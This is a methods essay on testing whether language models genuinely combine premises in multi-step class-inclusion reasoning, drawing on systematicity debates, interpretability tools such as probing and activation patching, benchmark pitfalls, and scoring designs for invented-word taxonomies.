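# Testing whether language models keep constituent structure and relations through multi-step inference

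## The three properties under test and the tools for testing them

Multi-step inference means drawing a conclusion that follows from several premises together but that no single premise states. Language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now answer many multi-step questions correctly. A model that answers correctly may have combined the premises, but it may also have recalled the conclusion from training or relied on which words tend to occur together. To find out which happened, an investigator needs a testable definition of "combining the premises" and a way to look inside the model.

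An invented taxonomy might have four premises: every dax is a blick, every blick is a wug, every wug is a zorp, and every fep is a wug. Dax, blick, wug and zorp form an *inclusion chain*, a series of classes in which each lies inside the next. Four further conclusions follow: every dax is a wug, every dax is a zorp, every blick is a zorp, and every fep is a zorp. It does not follow that every wug is a dax. Daxes and feps are both wugs, but the premises do not place either class inside the other, so they are an *incomparable pair* (they may still overlap). Blicks and feps are another.

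To derive "every dax is a wug" by combining the first two premises, a system must have separate access to their constituents. A *constituent* is a part of a complex representation that makes its own contribution to the whole and can recur in other wholes. In "every dax is a blick" the constituents are dax, blick and the relation of inclusion. A system that stored each premise as a single unit could recognise "every dax is a blick" when the sentence appeared again and mark it as true. It could not name a kind of blick, because nothing it stored would stand for blicks alone.

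The *middle term*, which links two premises by appearing in both, must also keep its meaning. Given "every item in this bag is a bat" and "every bat is a mammal", a system could have perfect access to the parts of both sentences and still conclude that every item in a bag of sports equipment is a mammal. The same error is harder to spot with an invented word. A model might treat "blick" as a kind of animal in one premise and a kind of tool in the next.

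Finally, the system must preserve inclusion at each step of the chain. A system could keep "blick" fixed but still treat "every dax is a blick" as a claim that daxes resemble blicks. Resemblance is symmetric and weakens over a chain. Such a system would accept each premise, accept "every dax is a zorp" less strongly, and perhaps accept that every dax is a fep, since both resemble wugs.

Right answers alone do not guarantee any of this. Five classes allow twenty sentences of the form "every X is a Y" with two different classes in them. Eight of these follow from the premises (counting the premises themselves) and twelve do not. A system that looked up all twenty verdicts in a table would score perfectly. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the philosopher Gareth Evans raised the same problem with a toy language of ten names and ten predicates. A speaker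 might understand its hundred sentences by combining the meanings of their parts or by memorizing each sentence separately, and the hundred sentences alone would not show which. Evans proposed adding a new word and testing how many other sentences containing it the speaker then understands. Similarly, if "every mip is a dax" is added to the taxonomy, a system that combines premises can work out that mips are blicks, wugs and zorps, while a table would need new entries for those conclusions.

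### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The demand for constituents comes from a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models thought as activation spreading through a network of simple units. They defended what they called the Classical view, in which thought consists of operations on structured symbols.

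Their smallest example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine writes "A&B" on a tape, and the expression "A" is literally part of that expression. A single rule for detaching a conjunct then works for every conjunction. The network they compare it with has a node for "A&B", a node for "A", and a connection between the two. Only the label "A&B" has parts, and the network doesn't use the label when it runs. They therefore say that a representation has constituent structure when, and only when, its parts have meanings of their own.

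Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence is *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to produce or understand some sentences comes with the ability to produce or understand related ones. No native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know only one of these, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. They explained systematicity by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. By the same reasoning, a system that can represent "every dax is a blick" should also be able to represent "every blick is a dax", even if only to judge that the second does not follow from the first.

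Shared parts can explain something only if they mean the same thing in each expression. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore required that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression in which it occurs. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help with "kick the bucket". They then applied the requirement to a chain of inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, the conclusion would no longer follow, even if the two meanings were similar. It also isn't enough for both relations to be transitive, meaning that they carry over from one link to the next. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about the relative speed of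 turtles and Ferraris. The example is about the relation, but the same requirement applies to the middle term, so "rabbits" must refer to the same animals in both premises.

The middle term poses a further difficulty because it changes position between the premises. "Blick" names the containing class in the first premise and the contained class in the second. In the usual vocabulary, a position in a structure is a *role*, the item that occupies it is a *filler*, and *binding* is the representation of which filler goes with which role. Some connectionists had suggested building the role into the item, with one primitive feature for "Mary as subject" and another for "Mary as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the two features have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. They also pointed out that an ungrouped set of such features cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and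 Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A system built this way would have one feature for "blick" as the containing class and another for "blick" as the contained class, with nothing to link them.

In a related argument about inference, Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that we do not find minds that can infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". A mind that can make one inference of a given logical form should be able to make others of the same form, a property they called *inferential coherence*. They made an exception for length, since it is unsurprising for a mind to manage a short case and fail on a much longer one. A model that handles inclusion chains of two steps but fails at eight has therefore not, on that evidence alone, violated the principle.

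For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a Classical system's representations must have parts, and the arrangement of those parts must cause what the system does next. Systematic behaviour is not enough, because a network can be built to show it without structured representations. They granted that a connectionist could build every network so that a node for "a loves b" always comes with a node for "b loves a". They objected that this stipulates the regularity without explaining it, since nothing in the architecture would prevent a network with only one of the two nodes. They also held that a machine containing structured symbols is not Classical if its operation does not depend on their structure.

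Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that machine-learning research has largely neglected this point, and that many benchmarks claim to address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge but test only behaviour. Researchers still dispute whether current models meet the original demand. The demand can be useful even to someone who leaves that question open and rejects the Classical theory of the human mind, because it specifies what investigators should look for beyond right answers.

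### What happens inside a language model

Most language models today are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for people without a research background. A model may well split an invented word such as "blick" too, so anyone examining the word's representation must first decide which token to look at.

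The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates them. The vector at one layer and token position is an *activation*. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It produces a longer answer by adding one token to the text and running again.

*Attention* is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens, giving more relevant tokens larger weights. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, and different heads can specialise in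 different relationships.

In models of this kind, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "Every dax is a blick. Every blick is a wug", the activation at the first occurrence of the middle term, "blick", cannot contain anything from the second sentence, while the activation at the second occurrence can contain information about daxes. The two vectors will therefore generally differ, even in a model that reasons perfectly. A test of stable meaning cannot require identical activations, and it has to separate changes in what "blick" stands for from changes in what else the model has added to the vector.

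A model can also draw on two kinds of knowledge. *In-weights knowledge* is stored during training in the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input and that stay fixed while the model answers. *In-context knowledge* comes from the current prompt and is carried in the model's activations. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, illustrate the difference with human examples. People know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, although they have probably never compared them. But if they are told, in scrambled order, that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, they may have to go through the links one at a time to conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe.

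If the test used a taxonomy of dogs, mammals and animals, a model could ignore the premises and still answer correctly from what it learned in training. Nonsense words like "dax" and "blick" largely prevent this. They may not prevent it entirely, because psychologists have long used words like "wug" and "dax" in experiments with children, so the words probably appear in the model's training data, though perhaps not in this arrangement.

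### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that an investigator trains to predict some property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as an example. The investigator collects sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on the activations from some sentences and tests it on those from the rest. High accuracy on the held-out sentences means the activations carry information about number that generalises beyond the training examples. For the taxonomy, the property might be whether one class is a subclass of another.

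The *logit lens* is a way to read a model's internal vectors without training anything extra. It takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for possible next tokens. The result is a ranked list of the tokens closest to that vector.

Probes and the logit lens leave the model's computation as it was. An *intervention* deliberately changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The change can be an erasure, an edit, or a replacement by an activation from another run. Replacement is *activation patching*, and Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris"; given "The Colosseum is in", it continues with "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

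1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and record the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position put in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run gives "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to produce the other answer. If it still gives "Rome", the information that determined the answer was elsewhere. Researchers repeat the patch across layers, positions and pairs of prompts to find where the effect occurs. They often call the three runs "clean", "corrupted" and "patched", as in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026). The replaced piece can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

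Patching is relevant to constituents because, if swapping one activation produces a different but sensible answer instead of wrecking the output, the activation must have a systematic structure. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) connects this argument to tensor product representations, a vector code that multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the products.

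A patch can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the suspected mechanism, so it needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two when patching attention heads. One takes the replacement activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words, so any effect that remains cannot depend on the particular words. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected mechanism. The authors attribute the effect to the mechanism only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

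### What each kind of evidence can establish

A model's behaviour on the inputs someone has tried is weak evidence about how it produces that behaviour. Vegner and colleagues recall a standard test of whether animals grasp the relations "same" and "different", in which the animal sees a pair of items and picks whichever of two other pairs matches it. Researchers took success as a sign of relational reasoning until later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied a set of items was. Failure is also ambiguous. A young child may know that a hidden toy still exists and not bother to look for it. Similarly, a model may represent the taxonomy correctly at one layer and lose the answer in later processing, so a wrong answer to "is every dax a zorp?" does not show which part of the inference failed.

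A successful probe shows that the activations contain information the probe can extract, but the model may not use it. Even if a probe can recover from the vector for "dax" that daxes are wugs, the model may answer the question by some other route. A tool's reading of an activation can also differ in smaller ways from the model's use of it. In an illustration from *PatchLens*, the logit lens applied at layer 20 to the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, yet patching that activation into the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

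Interventions provide the causal evidence that probes lack. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had evidently been using that information. But an intervention shows only that a certain change to a certain activation affects the output on the prompts tested. One success with dax and blick doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for feps, or for a chain one link longer.

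Probes and interventions are more informative together, particularly when the model makes an error. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that wrongly follows a singular subject with a plural verb. The investigator checks whether the probe classifies the activation as plural, then shifts the activation towards singular without changing anything else about it. If the model then produces the correct verb, this is evidence, though not proof, that it had represented the number wrongly and that this caused the error. The same method can be tried on a model that answers no when asked whether every dax is a wug. If a probe indicates that the model represents blicks as outside wugs, and moving them inside changes the answer to yes, the fault was probably in that one link.

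## Designing behavioural tests for constituents and inclusion chains

Investigators usually start with question-and-answer tests because they are the easiest of these tests to run. They can rule out many simple strategies and show which inferences are worth examining inside the model, but they cannot show how the model reaches an answer. The hard part is finding questions that would get different answers from a system that combines premises and one that doesn't.

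### Hadley's three levels

Fodor and Pylyshyn described systematicity as a link between abilities. In 1994 Robert Hadley restated it as a question about learning, asking how far a test sentence can differ from the training sentences before the system fails. Vegner and colleagues use Hadley's three levels of systematicity to classify current benchmarks.

A system has *weak systematicity* if it can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already appeared in the same position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it should handle "Mary loves John", since Mary has already been a subject and John an object. *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences inside other sentences. The outer sentence and the embedded sentence must both have familiar forms, and each word in the embedded sentence must have already appeared in the same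 position in some simple sentence. *Strong systematicity* requires the system to handle words in positions they never occupied in training. Hadley considered this level closest to what people do.

If a network learned the invented taxonomy from its four premises alone, "Every dax is a zorp" would require only weak systematicity, because "dax" has already appeared as the first noun in a sentence and "zorp" as the second. The other three derived conclusions would also require only weak systematicity. "Every wug is a dax" would require strong systematicity, because "dax" has never appeared as the second noun. "It is false that every dax is a wug" would test quasi-systematicity if the training sentences had also included some that begin "It is false that". Hadley's levels do not rank chains by length, because a longer chain adds premises without making any sentence more complex.

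The levels of systematicity are relative to training data, which makes them hard to apply to a pretrained language model. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, but it certainly included the frame "every X is a Y" with a vast number of words in both positions. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. With a pretrained model, investigators still control the prompt, so they can make the weaker claim, which others can check, that the model handled a word in a position where that word had not appeared in the prompt.

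### Writing the items

Role swaps are the simplest items to write. For every sentence that follows from the premises, the investigator also asks about its converse, so "every dax is a wug" comes with "every wug is a dax". *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) offers a good pattern, putting the same content into two valid argument forms and two invalid ones, including affirming the consequent ("if A then B; B; therefore A"). In the taxonomy, that error would be to argue that since every dax is a blick, and this is a blick, this is a dax. A model that answers from word preferences alone cannot do well on both the valid and the invalid version. Reversals seem to be a common error. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step, reversed reasoning accounted for 25.7% of the inference errors in one model's critiques and 13.3% in another's.

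Familiar words also have to appear in new positions, and the current taxonomy has a flaw here. In its premises, "dax" and "fep" never come last and "zorp" never comes first. A model could therefore ignore which words occurred together and answer yes whenever the question's first word has come first in some premise and its second word has come last in some premise. This rule gets 18 of the 20 answers right, failing only on "every wug is a blick" and "every fep is a blick". Adding the premises "every mip is a dax", "every rilk is a fep" and "every zorp is a kled" fixes the flaw. All five original classes then appear in both positions, so the rule accepts all twenty sentences, although only eight follow from the premises.

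Invented words keep the model from answering from memory, but they need to be chosen carefully. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with exceptions, generated words from letter statistics and then removed real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable runs of consonants. *QSTRBench* (2026), which tests spatial and temporal reasoning, was stricter and kept only seven-letter words at least two single-letter edits away from any word in an English dictionary. "Wug" would fail that test because it is one letter from "bug", and a model might well treat wugs as animals for that reason. Some bias towards particular words will survive any filter. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) therefore uses invented words in pairs and counterbalances them across items, so that a preference for one word leads to poor scores. With five classes, five versions of each item are enough to put every word in every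 position in the taxonomy once.

The order of the premises should vary too. If they always follow the chain, a model can compare where two words first appeared and call the earlier one the narrower class. Order also affects what the model can work out at each premise, since it can't use later text at that point. Four premises have 24 possible orders, few enough to try them all. For longer chains, the investigator can test a random sample of orders and report the result for the worst order as well as the average.

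Finally, some premises should be irrelevant. An example in *How to think step-by-step* (2024) asks whether Max, a wumpus, is happy, and includes the sentence "Jompuses are lorpuses". Neither class is connected to Max or the rest of the chain, so a model can discard the sentence without reasoning about it. A harder distractor branches off the chain. If the chain passes through "blick", for example, "every blick is a gront" gives the model a true but useless step to take. Irrelevant premises can also keep prompts the same length, if the investigator adds more of them to short chains than to long ones. A drop in accuracy on long chains then cannot be due to longer prompts.

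### How benchmark scores misled

Researchers learned to take such precautions partly from benchmarks whose scores depended on something other than systematicity. One of the best known is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. Given "jump thrice and turn left twice", a network should produce three jumps and two left turns. Networks trained from scratch did almost perfectly on randomly chosen test commands, a test that Vegner and colleagues suspect requires only weak systematicity. In a harder test, one command, such as "jump", appeared in training only by itself, and the network then had to carry out longer commands containing it. The best score was 1.2% for "jump" but 90.3% for "turn left".

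The 90% does not necessarily show that the networks had learned to combine "turn left" with other words. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, tested this by removing the connections that told a network which actions it had already produced. The two types of network they modified scored 92.0% and 90.8% on "turn left", better than the intact networks. The modified networks could succeed by translating the command piece by piece, in order. The researchers then reversed the task, so that networks had to recover a command from its actions, which requires keeping track of the output so far. The same two designs scored 18.6% and 16.9%.

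Such tricks solve only parts of SCAN, though people sometimes describe them as solving all of it. The cut networks scored below 3% on "jump" and below 20% on sequences longer than those in training. Adding 32 longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised their scores to almost 100%, but they still scored only 15.9% and 10.9% on the reversed task.

Low scores on COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) were misleading. A network had to translate English sentences into logical formulas, and it got credit only for reproducing the formula symbol for symbol. Many networks scored zero on sentences with new structures. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) noticed that the formulas wrote each variable as an "x", an underscore and a number, although the number alone identified the variable. They deleted the other two symbols, which left the sentences and their meanings unchanged, and trained the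 networks again. A transformer's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 91.9% when a name that had appeared only as a subject was used as an object, and from 62.4% to 81.1% for names that had appeared only in isolation.

However, the format change did not significantly help with new structures. Those gains also came from changes to the training data. COGS numbers each variable by the position of a word in the sentence, so deeply nested sentences require numbers the network has never produced. Joining existing examples into longer ones removed most of that problem. In another test, networks had to interpret "the cake on the plate" as a subject after seeing it only as an object. The transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5% when some training sentences began with the object or contained the filler word "um". It rose to 82.7% when the training data instead included sentences whose subjects had other kinds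 of modifiers. The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, numbers its variables at random and is harder than COGS overall, but the networks now score above zero on every part of it.

An inclusion test should require as little as possible beyond the inference itself. A yes or no answer is enough, and the investigator can repeat the test with "1" and "2" or "valid" and "invalid" to see whether the choice of labels affects the results.

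In 2023 Lake and Baroni presented a transformer that they said met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained it on 100,000 small artificial languages in which words stood for coloured discs or for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. For each language, the network saw a few translated examples and had to translate new strings. This *meta-learning* was meant to teach the network how to work out a new language from examples.

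Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 test languages combined their operations in a way that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word has which meaning. Even so, when they ran the published network ten times on every test string, its accuracy on the three worst languages was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, it confused "repeat twice" with "repeat three times", although the examples made the difference clear.

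In another language, Woydt and colleagues wrote new test strings and found errors that violated structure. The network had a consistent but wrong way of grouping the words, and it departed from that grouping on some strings with the same structure. A misunderstood rule could explain the consistent error but not the exceptions. They argue that inconsistent errors are much more serious and that a successful system should avoid them entirely. The distinction is also useful for the taxonomy. A model that accepts every converse systematically misreads "every X is a Y" as a symmetric relation. If a model instead rejects the converse "every wug is a dax" but accepts the converse in the same place when the words change, it is not following any rule about inclusion.

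Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, looked for such effects in the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the examples fixed, generated 100 new test strings, and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16% when it was yellow. The order of the examples also affected accuracy on that string, which was at most 70% in the original order and at most 86% after shuffling when either of two reasonable interpretations was counted as correct.

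These were small networks trained for a single task, so a large language model may not fail in the same way. But their failures show how much an average score can hide when a test doesn't vary the words and the order.

### The full answer key

Before running the taxonomy test, the investigator can work out what each shortcut strategy would score. The table gives the correct answer to "Does it follow that every X is a Y?" for all 20 ordered pairs, with X on the left and Y along the top.

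| X \ Y | dax | blick | wug | zorp | fep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dax | – | yes (stated) | yes (derived) | yes (derived) | no (incomparable) |
| blick | no (converse) | – | yes (stated) | yes (derived) | no (incomparable) |
| wug | no (converse) | no (converse) | – | yes (stated) | no (converse) |
| zorp | no (converse) | no (converse) | no (converse) | – | no (converse) |
| fep | no (incomparable) | no (incomparable) | yes (stated) | yes (derived) | – |

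There are four stated inclusions, four derived ones, eight converses and four sentences from incomparable pairs. The wording of the question matters because "no" means only that the sentence does not follow from the premises, which leave open whether every blick is a dax. If the model could choose between "true", "false" and "cannot tell", the right answer for the eight converses and the four sentences from incomparable pairs would be "cannot tell". Answering "false" would be a mistake, but a yes-or-no format hides it.

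A system with no representation of inclusion could give each class one number for how general it is: 1 for dax, 2 for blick, 3 for wug and 4 for zorp. It would answer yes to "Is every X a Y?" if X has the lower number. This rule gives the right answer for every pair in the main chain, in both directions. It also gives the right answers for fep paired with wug or zorp, as long as fep's number is below 3.

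The system can fail only on the incomparable pairs. To reject both "every dax is a fep" and "every fep is a dax", it must give the two classes the same number, and the same is true for blicks and feps. It cannot do both, because dax and blick have different numbers. If fep ties with dax, the system's only error is accepting "every fep is a blick", so it scores 19 out of 20. If fep ties with neither, it scores 18.

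The next table compares this system with other strategies.

| Strategy | Stated (4) | Derived (4) | Converse (8) | Incomparable (4) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer no | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Accept only sentences printed in the prompt | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Combine premises but ignore word order | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Check only whether each word has been in that position | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
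| Compare generality numbers, with fep tied to dax | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Combine premises | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

A system can reach a respectable total of 16 without drawing a single inference. Only the derived items detect this failure, only the converses detect a system that ignores word order, and only the incomparable items detect one that compares numbers. The investigator therefore has to report these three scores separately, along with a score for the stated items to check that the model has read the premises.

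A perfect score of 20 doesn't exclude a slightly more flexible version of the one-number system. Suppose it answers yes only when the second number is larger by at least 1, and fep's number is 1.5. Fep is too close to both dax and blick for the system to accept any of the four incomparable sentences, so it answers everything correctly. A model that turns a graded sense of generality into a yes or no might behave this way. Adding the premise "every mip is a dax" rules this system out. Mip and blick must be at least 2 apart, so fep cannot be less than 1 from both. The six classes give 30 ordered pairs, and the system can get at most 29 right.

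One error in 30 is easy to miss. Longer parallel branches make the difference much larger. If two branches have five classes each, a class can be less than 1 away from at most two classes on the other branch. There are 25 pairs with one class from each branch, and a system that gets each branch right internally must give a wrong answer on at least 15 of them. (Whether a model's errors depend on how far apart two classes lie in the ordering, known as the symbolic distance effect, provides further evidence about such a strategy.)

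### Scoring

A guessing baseline has to reflect the mix of answers. Coin flips give 50% on the 20 pairs, but always answering no gives 60%. The mix can also change with depth, the number of steps from the premises to the conclusion, which makes a curve of accuracy against depth hard to interpret. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a benchmark with three possible answers on which always answering "Unknown" would score 66% at depth 0 and 4% at depth 5. Balancing the answers made the chance level 33.3% at every depth.

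A wrong conclusion may also come from a misread premise. To separate the two, the investigator asks about each premise in its own prompt and calculates accuracy on the conclusion only for the items where the model got both premises right:

accuracy given the premises = (items with both premises and the conclusion right) ÷ (items with both premises right)

Say a model gets both premises right on 80 of 100 items, and gets the conclusion right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. Its accuracy on conclusions is 70% overall and 75% when it gets both premises right. The ten correct conclusions despite a premise error are worth reading individually, since lucky guesses and memory are both likely explanations.

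*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests the same link as a logical constraint: if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal. Scores on such constraints can mislead because an "if" statement counts as satisfied whenever one of its conditions fails. A model that rejects either premise passes automatically, and three independent coin flips would pass seven times out of eight. If we instead measure accuracy on the conclusion only for items where the model accepts both premises, coin flips score 50%. This measure is most useful when the premises come from the model's training. If they are printed in the prompt, answering a question about one of them is close to copying, so few items will be excluded.

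A model that sometimes misreads premises will make more errors on longer chains, even if it combines premises perfectly. If it reads each premise correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it reads all the premises correctly with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, when there are three, and about 0.66 when there are eight. If it guesses on yes-or-no questions whenever it has misread a premise, half of those guesses should be right, so its expected accuracy over three premises is about 0.93.

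The investigator should compare results on long chains with these figures. A model that scores 0.92 on chains of three may have no difficulty combining premises, while one that scores 0.60 does, unless its accuracy in reading the premises is much lower than 0.95. The investigator should also check the assumption that errors are independent, since a model that misunderstands "blick" will tend to misread both premises that contain it.

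*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested models on proving class inclusions in real ontologies, which are formal hierarchies of terms in fields such as medicine. The models got 92.3% of individual derivation steps right but only 80.3% of whole derivations. On a harder set, the figures were 79.7% and 32.4%. Independent errors would produce gaps of about this size if proofs took three steps in the first set and five in the harder one, although actual proofs vary in length.

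### Results by chain depth

Tests with invented taxonomies became common with PrOntoQA. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced this dataset. A typical item contains roughly 17 statements about invented categories such as vumpuses and dumpuses, the fact that Alex is a zumpus, and the question of whether Alex is hot. The correct chain runs from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, and dumpuses are not hot.

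InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote out its reasoning on this item and followed the chain correctly as far as dumpus. It then moved to a more general class instead of using the fact about heat. Two steps later it asserted that numpuses are jompuses, which is not among the premises. This led it back to zumpus, and it concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True". Readers can see where the reasoning went wrong from the written chain, but not from the answer alone.

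*Steamroller Problems* (2024) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on invented classes was between 87% and 95% at one to five steps, with no steady decline as depth increased. When the premises contradicted common knowledge, GPT-3 scored between 73% and 81%, a case of the content effect, while GPT-4 scored at least 96%. Accuracy varied with depth only when the prompts contained irrelevant statements. These models are several generations old, and the original test covers only short chains. According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, the released PrOntoQA data stops at four or five steps because its generator has only 17 class names. That paper introduces a new version with chains of up to 64 steps.

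Single syllogisms no longer separate the better models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether arguments were valid. The average score was 81.7%, but six models scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) found that language models handled a single chain of "all" statements but had more trouble when a problem combined several chains with other kinds of statement. They sometimes selected unnecessary premises along with the necessary ones.

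Studies that vary depth directly mostly find that accuracy declines as depth increases. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), two models' accuracy fell almost to chance on yes-or-no logic problems at a depth of eight, while irrelevant connections reduced it less. *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework* (2025) reports declines on four benchmarks of general logic, for instance from 60% to 40% on ProofWriter. The steepest decline was on RepublicQA, from 43% to zero. Its questions also became harder to read as the number of steps grew from four to six, so this result can't separate the effect of depth from that of difficult prose.

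Much now depends on whether the model may write out its reasoning. If it may, it can put "every dax is a wug" on the page and read it back, so each step needs only one new combination. To find out whether it can carry an intermediate result in its activations, the investigator has to ask for the answer straight away. *ImplicitHop* (2026) did this with chains of relations under invented names, hidden among 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models were right at least 94% of the time for up to three steps. At six steps Kimi managed 29% and the other two were at chance. (They did far worse when they had to recall the facts from training, as in two-hop factual questions.)

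*Think Fast* (2026) puts the limit somewhat higher, reporting that the best models can reliably follow five or six steps without writing anything down. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results are compatible. Neither used class inclusion, but they suggest that the taxonomy test should use chains of two to eight steps, with the model answering immediately. That range should include some chains that current models manage easily and some that they cannot.

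## Telling step-by-step inference from stored orderings and similarity

If two models get the same score on a set of inclusion chains, but one fails mostly on classes far apart in the chain and the other mostly on neighbours, they are probably answering in different ways. Psychologists have long used such error patterns to study *transitive inference*, working out that A ranks above C from the premises that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Most comparable experiments on language models also use orderings, such as people ranked by height, rather than classes.

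### Comparing ranks or following premises

Russin and colleagues describe two ways to answer a question about an ordering. In the *geometric* strategy, a system has already placed every item on a scale and compares the positions of the two items. In the *algebraic* strategy, it starts at one item and follows the premises link by link until it reaches the other. *Symbolic distance*, the number of links between the items, affects the two strategies differently. In the earlier example of heights, Leo and Zoe are at distance three because Max and Owen come between them.

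Suppose the stored positions are whole numbers and the comparison adds some random error, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The system gives a wrong answer only if the error is big enough to cancel the difference between the positions. At distance d, this gives

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracy therefore rises with distance, and the system makes a single comparison however far apart the items are. This rise is the *symbolic distance effect*, which researchers have found in people, monkeys and pigeons.

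A system that follows premises can set off in either direction. If it chooses the right one, it reaches the other item in d steps. If it chooses the wrong one, it comes to the end of the ordering and can infer that the other item must lie on the opposite side. Suppose it can take at most K steps and guesses if it hasn't finished by then. If the walk needs L steps,

P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K).

Russin and colleagues leave the two end items out of the questions. Half of the walks then take d steps, where d is the distance between the two items in the question. The other half run to an end of the ordering, which takes (n − 1 − d)/2 steps on average for n items. The overall average is (n − 1 + d)/4 steps, which grows with d. Questions about neighbouring items need no steps because a premise already gives the answer.

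The table shows the results for nine items when σ is 3 and K is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, the values Russin and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when comparing ranks | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy when following premises | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |
| Average steps when following premises | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

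A fall in accuracy with distance is the *reverse symbolic distance effect*. It depends more on the step limit than the ordinary effect depends on the amount of noise. A system limited to one step would finish a walk only if it started next to an end of the ordering and moved towards that end. Distant pairs are more likely to include an item next to an end, so beyond distance one this system would be more accurate on distant pairs. The average number of steps needed still rises with distance, so reasoning length is worth measuring as well as accuracy.

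### Familiar and new orderings

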